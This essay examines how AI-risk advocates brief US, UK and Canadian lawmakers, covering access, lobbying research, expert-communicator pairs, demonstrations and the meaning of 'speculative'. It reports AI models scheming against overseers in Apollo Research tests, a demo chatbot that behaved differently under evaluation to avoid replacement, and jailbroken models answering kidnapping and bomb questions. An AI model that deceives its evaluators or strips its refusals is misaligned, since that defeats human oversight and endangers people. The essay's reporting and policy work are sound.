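Once the consultation response was finished, Orpheus wrote to everyone he had met. He also sent personal messages after especially good meetings. Staffers have something like 100 priorities, so he thinks even reminding them of AI risk is of some use. But he believes most of his impact came from the minority who kept in touch by sending him questions, introducing him to colleagues or working with him on proposals. He counts about four staffers, roughly one for every 15 meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill pass. He introduced several sympathetic staffers to other people, and he would now know whom to call if he wanted a bill to pass.

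Introductions may become easier to get as a campaign grows. García Martínez and her colleagues started with no contacts in the UK Parliament, and the first few supporters were the hardest to win. She says that once they had about 40 to 50 supporters, parliamentarians began introducing her to other members and meetings became easier to arrange. But constituents were also emailing their MPs about AI more often over the same period, and deepfakes were in the news, so it is hard to tell how much the introductions helped.

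### Does the communicator need connections?

ControlAI is the best evidence that a communicator can get meetings without insider networks. Miotti and colleagues report that about one staff member personally briefed 18 members of Congress and over 90 congressional offices in five months. ControlAI's staff say the people who started its work with lawmakers had no such networks and at most a few years' policy experience. In Canada, one person with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

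The five-month figure is uncertain. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives the same US totals for about nine months and 1.2 full-time staff, and ControlAI's page about its US work dates the start to mid-2025. The totals work out to 18 offices a month over five months, or 10 over nine. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, so this isn't an independent check. Even 10 offices a month is a lot for one person. The share of senior people is also high, with about one member of Congress for every five offices. In the CREDO experiment, only about one in 18 of the offices that agreed to see ordinary constituents offered a meeting with the member. The comparison is loose, because CREDO stopped after two emails and its bill, which was about a chemical, was not a prominent issue.

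ControlAI had some substitutes for connections. By the time it started working in the United States, it could tell offices that dozens of British lawmakers had backed its campaign. It also has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about three quarters of them American, and gives the public an online tool for writing to lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues say that with $500 million a year they would hire advocates "with very strong pre-existing networks", so they evidently think networks are worth paying for.

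The same commenter on Orpheus's account believes that the work takes extraordinary charm. They tried AI policy in Washington in 2018, by their own admission without success, and claim that doing it well requires, among other things, a sense of humour close to a professional comedian's. This claim is based on little more than one person's bad experience, and the Canadian novice seems to be a counterexample.

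The commenter also argues that advocates who visit staffers are often talking to the wrong people. The commenter says that staffers are good at making visitors feel heard, but that lobbyists write the bills, and Congress, government agencies and companies make the real decisions by bargaining with each other. The commenter had left domestic AI policy three and a half years earlier and admits not knowing how Congress makes AI policy. Orpheus, who had just been in Washington, thought that people overestimate how much goes on in secret and that nobody was really in control of the issue.

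Even so, the commenter may be right that some meetings matter much more than others. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister, because it mostly briefs MPs and peers outside the government. The ministers may have ignored the companies, but they can act on what they hear, while a backbencher mostly has to persuade someone else.

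### What lobbyists' fees reveal

Professional lobbying offers better data on the value of connections, because US law requires lobbying firms to report who worked for each client, on what issues and for how much money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2011) used these reports to study former congressional staffers who lobbied between 1998 and 2008. These lobbyists might earn well because of whom they know or because they are good at the job. To separate the two explanations, the study looked at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress, since the lobbyist then lost a connection in office but still knew as much about policy.

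When a senator left office, the revenue of the senator's former staffers who had become lobbyists fell by 24%, compared with lobbyists whose former bosses were in the same party and chamber and stayed. That was about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. The drop came within six months, and three years later revenue was still about 20% lower. Revenue fell by 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and by 31% if the senator had sat on the Appropriations Committee, with no clear drop if the senator had sat on neither. There was no clear effect for House members as a whole, although lobbyists lost 35% when a member of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee left. Only 88 lobbyists in the sample had worked for a senator who left, so the figures for single committees are based on few people.

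Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared connections with expertise across the whole lobbying industry, covering about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. This is a rough measure. When they checked it on 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39% had donated to the relative.

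They measured expertise by how narrowly a lobbyist's paid work was concentrated. Their index squares each issue's share of the work and adds up the squares, so a lobbyist with one issue scores 1 and a lobbyist who divides the work equally among four scores 0.25. The average was 0.34, about the score for three equal issues. For some tests they used a simpler measure, defining a specialist as someone who does at least a quarter of their work on the same issue every year.

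Connections seemed to influence what lobbyists worked on. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists who had donated to that politician were more likely than others to take up the committee's issues, though the effect was small. A lobbying contract cost 3 to 5% more if the team included a specialist in a relevant issue, and 8 to 10% more if it included someone connected to a politician who worked on such an issue. When the researchers estimated how much each lobbyist added to the price, specialists earned no premium.

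Expertise seemed to help lobbyists talk to the other party. About 26% of the specialists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. This is encouraging for a technical expert whose communicator has worked for only one party. Bertrand and colleagues note that large lobbying firms employ few people with technical training, even for subjects such as biotechnology and nuclear energy. The firms may be leaving the technical substance to their clients, which would be a commercial version of the team model.

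The CREDO experiment helps explain what the extra money buys. All of CREDO's visitors had donated to political campaigns, but its emails mentioned this to only a third of the offices, which Kalla and Broockman chose at random. The other offices got the standard email about constituents.

| Most senior person offered | Offices told of donors | Offices told of constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 7.8% | 2.4% |
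| Chief of staff or above | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 48.4% | 43.3% |

Donors were about as likely as constituents to get a meeting, and chance could easily explain the gap of five percentage points. But donors were more likely to be offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff. Eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donors offered one, compared with three of the other 127. The numbers are small, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

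An unconnected communicator can therefore get a pair a meeting, and a connected one is probably worth having when the pair needs a particular powerful person, such as a committee chair. Connections may also matter more as more people lobby on AI. In 2023 advocates were explaining an unfamiliar subject to curious offices, which is quite different from lobbying in a fight over tax. Bertrand and colleagues found that when Congress became busy with an issue, specialists in it did not earn more, and most of the extra business went to non-specialists who took up the issue. If the same happens with AI, staffers will have more people to choose from when they want an explanation, and a good cold email may no longer be enough to get a meeting.

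### Meetings and policy

None of these studies shows that access changes laws. Lobbyists' fees reflect what clients hope to get. In the CREDO experiment, nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. The proportion who cosponsored was the same whether or not their offices had heard about donors, but Kalla and Broockman point out that nine is too few to conclude anything about the effect of access on legislation.

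The results for AI advocates are similarly thin compared with the number of meetings:

| Advocates | Staff and time | Access | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus, US | One person, two months | 50–70 meetings | About four well-placed allies |
| CAIP, US | A small team, two years | 406 meetings with staffers | Changes to three draft bills |
| ControlAI, US | About one person, five to nine months | 18 members, over 90 offices | Public statements and hearings still a goal |
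| ControlAI, Canada | One person, about six months | 89 lawmakers | Several parliamentary hearings |

CAIP's changes were useful. In one case, it got an office to expand the powers a bill would give a safety body. It also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. But it averaged only one amended draft for every 135 meetings, and a draft is far from becoming law. One former employee said nobody really knows whether CAIP's work had any impact.

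CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Its director, Green-Lowe, had publicly appealed for donations and warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. The former employee blames some mixture of CAIP's own failings, donors who expect too much of advocacy groups and donors who prefer research. People who know the funders told the employee that CAIP had hired too quickly, leaving staff in the wrong jobs and gaps in skills, including technical expertise. If so, CAIP had plenty of access but too few experts to make use of it.

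Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. This is a guess by someone who was arguing for more advocates, and the technology staffers who answered Orpheus's emails surely had more time. But the estimate may be about right for an ordinary office, in which case a single half-hour meeting would use up all the time a staffer has for AI that year. A communicator who lets the conversation wander through deepfakes, jobs and China may not get another chance to make the request until the following year.

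## The briefing itself: who explains what, and with what evidence

A lobbying meeting in Washington typically lasts about half an hour, according to PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*. ControlAI offers British parliamentarians 45-minute briefings, long enough for two people to share the talking. García Martínez had briefed about 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

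García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of these parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear from someone about the risks.

### Michael and Jan

García Martínez uses a scene from the sitcom *The Office* to show how two people can complement each other. Two managers, Michael and Jan, meet a client. Jan is formal and has a strategy. Michael is relaxed and friendly, and he wins the deal without pitching the product. García Martínez thinks too much formality makes it hard to build trust, but she also wants lawmakers to understand the problem and care about it, which takes more than liking the visitor. She suggests that when two people present together, "one can lead with warmth, the other with clarity".

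This divides the work by style, while the team model divides it by knowledge. Michael and Jan both know about paper. García Martínez doesn't say that the clear member of a ControlAI pair has a technical background, and she trained as an economist. ControlAI's record is therefore only indirect evidence about pairing a spokesperson with a technical expert. The two divisions will often coincide, since the person who explains neural networks usually has to be the clear one. But if the researcher is more likeable, the communicator may have to supply the structure.

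### Forty-five minutes, step by step

The illustrative timetable below combines García Martínez's advice with PauseAI's sample agenda for a 30-minute meeting, which allows 5 minutes for introductions, 10 for the issue, 5 for the ask and 10 for questions to the staffer. Neither source assigns roles to a communicator and a technical expert, so the roles and the exact minutes are guesses.

| Minutes | Step | Main speaker | The other person's job |
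|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Opening | Communicator | Listen for what the lawmaker cares about |
| 5–12 | First explanation | Communicator | Answer doubts about the experts' motives |
| 12–22 | How AI works and why control is hard | Technical expert | Stop the jargon |
| 22–34 | Questions | Whoever knows the answer | Bring the conversation back |
| 34–40 | The ask | Communicator | Correct any overstatement |
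| 40–45 | Close | Communicator | Note what the pair still has to answer |

The communicator opens by greeting the lawmaker by name, introducing both visitors and asking a question. García Martínez likes to recall a guest on Spanish television who complained that he had come to talk about his book and nobody had mentioned it. She assumes that every parliamentarian has a "book", a favourite subject, and looks for it beforehand in Hansard, the official record of what members say in Parliament. The risk is that the lawmaker enjoys the subject and spends a quarter of an hour on it. To move the meeting on without interrupting, the expert can take something the lawmaker has just said, such as a worry about the local hospital's computers, and use it as the first example.

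If García Martínez tells a lawmaker that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker will probably ask how, and she feels she lacks the standing to answer convincingly on her own. So she opens by quoting the extinction statement and handing over the list of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who signed it. Lawmakers read the names, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on the list. She tells those who seem surprised that she was too, and that she asked herself what was driving the concern. A spokesperson paired with an expert can naturally turn to the expert at this point.

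Some lawmakers reply that technology executives exaggerate to attract investment. García Martínez answers that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are also worried, that Hinton left Google to speak about his concerns, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This answer is reasonable, but it still relies on who believes the claim. A technical expert can give reasons that don't depend on the executives' honesty.

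The spokesperson then hands over to the expert, who has about ten minutes to explain why AI might be hard to control. García Martínez uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they produce a modern AI system by training a neural network on large amounts of data, and they can learn little about how the network works by looking inside it. The expert can then describe an experiment. In 2025 García Martínez was using tests by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which models sometimes schemed against the people overseeing them. She recommends replacing such examples as new studies appear.

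Experts tend to assume their listeners know too much. They go back one step in the explanation when the listener needs two or more, and they use terms such as "frontier system" without explaining them. A lawmaker may be embarrassed to ask what these terms mean, but the communicator can ask without losing face. The communicator can also raise a misunderstanding García Martínez often encounters, that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. The system only has to work out that the strategy its developers intended isn't the best one for reaching its goal.

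The simplest rule is that the expert answers questions about AI and the communicator answers questions about politics, but some questions are hard to classify. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, the board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. An expert might spend ten minutes explaining safety testing. García Martínez would ask whether boards always manage to prevent harm, which addresses the belief behind the objection. But a staffer who told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones, needed someone to describe what current systems can do.

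García Martínez compares AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft because companies in those industries have to show that a product is safe before the public uses it. The comparison works well, but a lawmaker who knows about bridges may want to discuss them instead, and the communicator then has to bring the conversation back to AI. A lawmaker may also reject the comparison. The expert responds if the objection is that AI isn't like those industries, and the communicator responds if it is that those industries already have too many rules.

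The communicator asks for the signature and then stops talking. At this stage the communicator is more likely than the expert to distort something, because it is tempting to tell a wavering lawmaker that signing will stop superintelligence. The expert should correct that claim at once, even if that means losing the signature. A lawmaker who repeats it in a debate and hears a minister refute it will not want to see either of them again.

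At the end of a meeting, García Martínez asks the parliamentarian whether a colleague might be interested. She also leaves newspaper articles behind, which the parliamentarian has usually already asked to keep. PauseAI recommends sending a thank-you email that repeats the request straight after the meeting, and another email two weeks later. If the expert wrote down a technical question that nobody could answer in the meeting, the second email can answer it.

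Taking notes is awkward for a lone presenter. García Martínez once wrote so frantically that a parliamentarian became slightly uneasy. She also watches for when the lawmaker writes something down or stops paying attention, and adjusts her pitch accordingly. Taking notes and watching the lawmaker are both easier for someone who isn't speaking. This may be the best practical reason to send two people, although the second person doesn't need to be a technical expert.

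The lawmaker also has to be able to repeat the argument afterwards. A supporter who is asked why they signed can't just say that some nice people gave a compelling pitch, so García Martínez keeps the pitch short and avoids dense technical detail. Some supporters later become spokespeople themselves. By July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the push to recognise AI as a security threat, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* A peer has far better access to other peers than any advocate does, but she will usually talk to them without a technical expert present.

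### The word "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed them. But by 5 May 2026, lgonza reports, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

The wording may have helped, because lawmakers could support the statement without declaring that AI could cause human extinction. Its first sentence says, correctly, that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for the world to treat the risk as a priority. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* then asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised. The boldest sentence comes between these two and doesn't use the word "extinction", but it does say, without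 attribution, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The staffers may have been right that few politicians would predict extinction themselves.

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had agreed to support the campaign. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, gives about one in two, and lgonza gives 48.5%, counting only politicians who were not supporters before the meeting. The rise could be due to practice, but it is also easier for politicians to join a campaign that many others already support.

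The briefings don't account for all the signatures. lgonza mentions more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78. If the two figures cover the same meetings, nearly 50 of the 125 signed by email or before a briefing started. lgonza attributes only about 5 to 10 signatures to emails from members of the public.

It is hard to tell how much the format contributed. Everyone in the sample had agreed to spend 45 minutes with a group that warns about AI, so they were probably more open to the message than their colleagues who never replied. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after a briefing by one person or after reading two pages. García Martínez gave briefings alone and with a colleague, but she doesn't report separate success rates. ControlAI could test the format fairly easily by tossing a coin before each meeting to decide whether to send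 a second person.

lgonza's comparison with eight other British campaigns is the only attempt at a benchmark. It covers the speed of recruitment, and it can't separate the effect of pairs from that of persistence or a good mailing list. These are four of the campaigns, with the rates worked out from lgonza's figures:

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Time | Per year | Staff working on Parliament | Per staff member per year |
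|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI did well for a campaign that started without contacts on a subject few politicians had considered. But lgonza's claim that it recruited more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour depends on whether Zero Hour had one person working on Parliament or two. Politicians who supported The Big Ask signed a parliamentary motion, which committed them to little. Even so, it is the only one of the four campaigns that led to a climate law, and the only one lgonza directly credits with a law on its subject.

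ControlAI has since asked more of its supporters. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI model in an emergency. Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. In September he introduced a bill ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* cautions that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

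That month more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November, Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed the original statement, was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on the subject, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

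A campaign needs technical experts more at this stage than when it was collecting signatures. A lawmaker can sign a statement about "superintelligent AI" without defining the term, but a bill has to define it precisely enough for a company to know whether it is breaking the law.

### Experts in person and experts on paper

Advocates can supply technical substance by bringing an expert, citing absent ones or showing the lawmaker a working system. Citing experts is the cheapest option because it takes only a printed page, which can list people who would never have time to visit a backbencher. García Martínez uses this approach for loss of control, citing the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which Bengio led, and a security conference speech in which the British technology secretary said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. A Labour MP will find it hard to call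 that view eccentric when a Labour minister has expressed it.

But a list of worried experts gives no idea of how many others disagree. MPs can easily discover that there is disagreement. The House of Commons Library writes impartial briefings for members, and Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, tells them that there are "ongoing disagreements" about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. An MP who reads this after a meeting in which nobody mentioned any disagreement may feel misled. An expert in the room can explain what the experts disagree about. (Who counts as an expert is a dispute of its own.)

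The effect of an expert's visit on policy is as hard to measure as that of any other meeting. In July 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford told MPs in person that the UK could not rely on access to the world's most advanced AI. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) notes that a Commons committee published a report with very similar conclusions the next day. The committee must have finished its report before the briefing, so the researchers may have influenced it earlier or simply agreed with it.

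In Canada, ControlAI used experts at the parliamentary hearings that followed its first briefings. The witnesses included Miotti and ControlAI's one staff member there, along with Malo Bourgon of MIRI, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. This seems an efficient use of technical experts' limited time, because their answers at a hearing go on the public record, whereas in 100 introductory briefings they would mostly explain what a neural network is.

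### Demonstrations

García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. Several groups have tried similar demonstrations in Congress.

On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building. CAIP provided the venue and brought in the audience, but left the technical content to student teams from 14 universities. Their demonstrations dealt with biological threats, fake audio and false reports about drones, according to CAIP's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, and many staffers tried them.

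Two of the demonstrations came from MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works on AI alignment. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes one about automated phone calls with realistic voices and another about deception. Alice Blair and Alek Westover presented the second in roughly five minutes. They opened with the example of a politician who secretly disagrees with the voters. Because voters can replace the politician, he or she has a reason to behave well in public and act on those private views only when nobody is looking.

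They then showed a hospital chatbot whose programmers were checking whether it gave cost-effective advice, and would replace it if it didn't. By default, the chatbot told people with severe injuries to seek emergency treatment. The students instructed it to keep costs down. It followed this instruction during evaluation but otherwise went back to its usual advice.

The demonstration was clever, but it needed someone to explain it. The chatbot's secret behaviour was to send badly injured people to hospital, which is what most of us would want, so a staffer could reasonably conclude that it was right to lie. The students meant to show that the programmers could not tell from their tests how the chatbot would behave afterwards. The script's line that the chatbot, like the politician, "does not want to be replaced" could also easily mislead a listener into thinking that deception requires a conscious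 machine.

The students learned several things that would help anyone planning a demonstration:

- They chose reliability over drama. The model's answers varied even with its randomness turned down to zero, so they wrote a very careful prompt and avoided flashier behaviour such as blackmail. Every run worked.
- Staffers understand politicians better than students do. The comparison with a politician was useful as a quick pointer, but the students think it would have been a mistake to dwell on it.
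- They found that it worked to begin by laying out the problem. People who are used to arguing about AI risk tend to answer objections that nobody in the room has raised.
- Newer models can often tell when they are in a test, which makes a demonstration like this one harder to set up. An older model may work better, and the presenter can add that this is what last year's systems could do.

Staffers seemed receptive, and one called the demonstration terrifying, but staffers are usually polite to visitors. García Martínez looks instead for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. There is no public record of the students' talk leading to anything like that. The students also made several requests, including compulsory outside audits, proof of safety before development, and international coordination. A staffer with a few minutes at each table would have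 struggled to know which one mattered most.

In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security invited all members of the House to a closed-door demonstration by researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre. The researchers compared ordinary AI models, which refuse to help with violence, with models altered so that they no longer refuse. Members could type in their own questions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the committee, describes the session.

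Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, was struck by how easily anyone could obtain such tools. Members told Axios that the session had made regulation feel more urgent to them (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). Letting Garbarino choose his own question was a good idea because no one could suspect the researchers of having prepared the answer.

But a fast and confident answer can still be wrong. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, said afterwards that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. He didn't say whether the instructions would have worked, and few members of Congress could tell. A technical expert has to explain how much the model adds to what a determined person could find anyway. Otherwise a demonstration is quite likely to mislead its audience, even though nothing in it was faked.

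Demonstrations also shift the conversation towards misuse, because it takes only a few seconds to show a model answering a criminal's question. Loss of control is much harder to show, because it mostly concerns systems more capable than any that can be brought to a committee room. The students' chatbot tried to show it, but needed five minutes of explanation. Advocates who care mainly about loss of control therefore need a communicator who can bring the conversation from the frightening example back to the policy they want. Otherwise, a staffer may come away wanting to draft a bill about kidnapping instead.

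### When the companies do the briefing

OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the staff of the same House committee in the same week. Both briefings covered new models that were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic was withholding its model from public release for that reason, and OpenAI was releasing its own in stages. The committee's aide described the sessions as "proactive engagement". OpenAI said it had also briefed the White House and other committees in both chambers that week.

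This is the advocates' format with more resources. A company has staff who know Congress, engineers who built the system, and a product that nobody else can examine. It also has an interest in the outcome, because the people it briefs may later write the rules for its products. When executives of AI companies publicly warned in September 2026 that their systems could endanger humanity, an Associated Press report raised the question of what they had to gain (Global News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*). The companies may well have been right about their models in April, but the staffers at the classified briefing mostly had to take their word for it.

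In Britain, the companies do much of their talking to ministers. By lgonza's count, the industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one in meetings about AI at the technology department alone.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best-known signatories of the extinction statement, and García Martínez makes a point of showing lawmakers their names. A lawmaker who has already attended a company briefing may ask why these executives signed the statement but continue to build the technology. An advocate's expert with no stake in an AI company can discuss that more freely than a company's engineer could, and can also tell a staffer what to ask at the next classified session.

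### One person for both jobs

García Martínez has heard technical researchers say that their training makes them unsuited to talking to lawmakers. She disagrees, because some of her colleagues at ControlAI come from technical research and do excellent work with lawmakers and the public. She is inclined to speak well of her colleagues, but the Canadian campaign supports her view.

The person who runs it was new to policy but had been a senior safety scientist in Bengio's research group. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, written under the forum name Ishual (2026), he calls himself a "one-man army". He held his first meeting in July 2025. By November 2026 he had given more than 200 briefings and personally briefed over 135 lawmakers, including over 100 of the roughly 335 MPs, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support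 ControlAI's Canadian statement.

If he had briefed all 40, his success rate would be about 30%, close to the one in three that García Martínez reported when pairs led most of her briefings. That is lower than the later British figure of almost half, but the Canadian statement only became public in June 2026, and its wording and the politicians are different. The comparison is too rough to show that a second person adds nothing, but it does show that one technically trained person can brief alone well enough to win over dozens of lawmakers.

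People can also learn in the other direction. García Martínez started as an economist, and over more than 140 briefings she faced policy questions that she and her colleagues thought about for months. She doesn't claim to have mastered every technical detail, and she probably doesn't need to for an introductory briefing, because most of her listeners have only used ChatGPT to help with a speech and the list of signatories provides the authority she lacks.

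A technically literate advocate can usually manage a first meeting alone. Talking to staffers is a good way to find out whether an advocate is ready, because they ask more questions than their bosses and are franker about what they didn't understand. García Martínez tries new arguments on them, but she generally keeps about 80% of the pitch fixed.

A separate expert is more useful when the lawmaker used to be a programmer, when the pair is running a live demonstration that could fail, or when an office is ready to draft a bill. These meetings are less common than first briefings and tend to come later. An organisation with one researcher and several communicators might do best to save the researcher for these meetings.

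## Calling a technical view speculative: what the label does

A lawmaker drafting a bill will probably ask the technical expert what they really think will happen. An honest answer usually goes beyond what anyone has observed. The expert might believe, for instance, that within ten years nobody will be able to switch off the most capable AI systems. Saying "this is speculative" first is honest, but "speculative" has several meanings, and a listener who picks the wrong one will misjudge the risk.

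### Four things "speculative" can mean

An expert who calls a view speculative might mean any of these:

- There is little direct evidence. Nobody has seen the event happen, sometimes because it can't happen yet.
- The view depends on a long chain of inference. Every step may be plausible, but the conclusion needs all of them.
- The probability is low.
- Experts disagree.

Little direct evidence and low probability often go together, but they don't have to. Szilárd's letter to Roosevelt called a chain reaction in uranium "almost certain" when nobody had yet produced one, so there was little direct evidence for it. Conversely, ten heads in a row from a fair coin is improbable, but no expert disputes that the chance is 1 in 1,024.

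The most damaging mistake is to hear "little evidence" as "low probability". Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in five and calls the estimate speculative because nobody can test it. The staffer writes down "speculative" and tells the member of Congress that the risk is remote. The member now believes something the expert would deny, even though both the expert and the staffer were careful.

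Long chains of inference are weaker than they look. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines structured arguments that an AI system is safe to release. In a seven-part fragment of one such argument, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. The same arithmetic applies to arguments that AI is dangerous. But it assumes that the conclusion needs every part and that the parts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it. So an expert who can describe three separate ways to lose control of an AI system has a better case than one who describes a single way in great detail.

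Disagreement among experts about risk scenarios is also easy to misread as doubt about the danger itself. In a statement to US senators, Hodan Omaar quoted a 2020 survey of risk scenarios that found it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". This is a fair complaint about the field, but experts who disagree about the scenario may still agree about the danger, just as doctors can agree that a patient is ill while disagreeing about the disease.

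### What the label does for the pair

Calling a view speculative lets an expert who thinks catastrophe is quite likely share that view without presenting it as a finding. The expert can say that everything so far came from published results and that what follows is their own guess.

The label also limits the damage if the lawmaker finds the guess absurd. The communicator has vouched for the bill and the published results but not for the guess, so the conversation can go on. The organisation's position doesn't depend on the guess either. In his dialogue with hath, Orpheus says that CAIS approved his 2023 trip to Washington but did not tell him to make it. However, his emails introduced him as someone from CAIS, and a staffer would probably not have noticed the difference unless he pointed it out. If a pair wants to keep personal and organisational views separate, one of them has to say which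 views are personal.

This separation works only if the policy request makes sense without the speculative view. A rule that AI companies must report serious incidents is sensible even if the expert's guess is wrong, but there is little reason to ban superintelligence if it is impossible or harmless. Advocates who ask for a ban therefore have to defend the view that supports it, and calling that view speculative will make the lawmaker wonder why they want a law based on it.

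It is probably better for the expert to apply the label than for the communicator to do it. If the communicator interrupts to say "that's a bit speculative", the lawmaker may conclude that the two visitors disagree. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes an experiment in which readers trusted scientists and journalists more when news stories attributed more uncertainty to the scientists who had done the work. Trust also tended to be lower when experts openly disagreed than when they agreed that something was uncertain. The findings are mixed, since another study in the review found more trust in the medical profession when outside researchers raised the doubts. Still, a pair can easily avoid appearing to disagree by deciding beforehand which of the expert's views need a label.

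Experts can also abuse the label by treating it as permission to say anything. If an expert describes robot armies for ten minutes and then adds that this is speculative, the lawmaker will remember the robot armies more than the caveat.

### One claim in four parts

The claim "Advanced AI could escape human control" usually combines an observation, an inference, a forecast and a policy. The table separates them, using invented numbers for the forecast.

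| Part | What the expert might say | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | In some tests, AI models have deceived the people overseeing them | Established for those models in those tests |
| Inference to stronger systems | More capable models would deceive people more successfully, and current training methods would not reliably prevent it | Inference from limited evidence; experts disagree |
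| Forecast | There is a 10% chance that people will lose control of such a system by 2040 | The expert's own estimate; anything from 2% to 30% seems reasonable |
| Policy conclusion | The government should be able to order a data centre to shut down | The organisation's judgement about costs and benefits |

The observation is the easiest part to check, so the expert should say exactly which model deceived whom and what instructions it had. The MIT students who showed Congress a deceptive chatbot had to write a very careful prompt to make it behave the same way every time. An expert who leaves out a detail like that is overclaiming, even though the deception happened.

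Most of the disagreement is about the inference. Those who accept it argue that as a model gets better at planning and persuasion generally, it will also get better at deceiving people, while its developers can still learn little from looking inside it. Critics respond that developers are also getting better at training models and detecting deception. Who is right depends mainly on whether methods of control improve as fast as the systems do, which no test of a current model can settle.

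The forecast is easier to discuss if the expert breaks it up further. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that anyone builds such a system by 2040, and a 20% chance of losing control of it if someone does. Multiplying the two gives 10%. A lawmaker who thinks the technology is mostly hype might put the first number at 5%, which lowers the result to 1%. They then know that they disagree about the speed of progress, not about whether AI can be controlled.

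The policy conclusion doesn't follow from the other three parts. A lawmaker might accept all three and still decide that a shutdown power would be useless because companies would move their computers abroad. Another might reject the forecast but want the power anyway, in case hackers take over a data centre.

Real testimony sometimes separates fact from opinion quite well. In a summary for a Senate committee, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) wrote that the internal workings of many current systems are unknown. He wrote separately that many researchers "feel" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across a wide range of tasks, is on the horizon. The verb is a modest label, but senators can tell from it that they are reading about an opinion.

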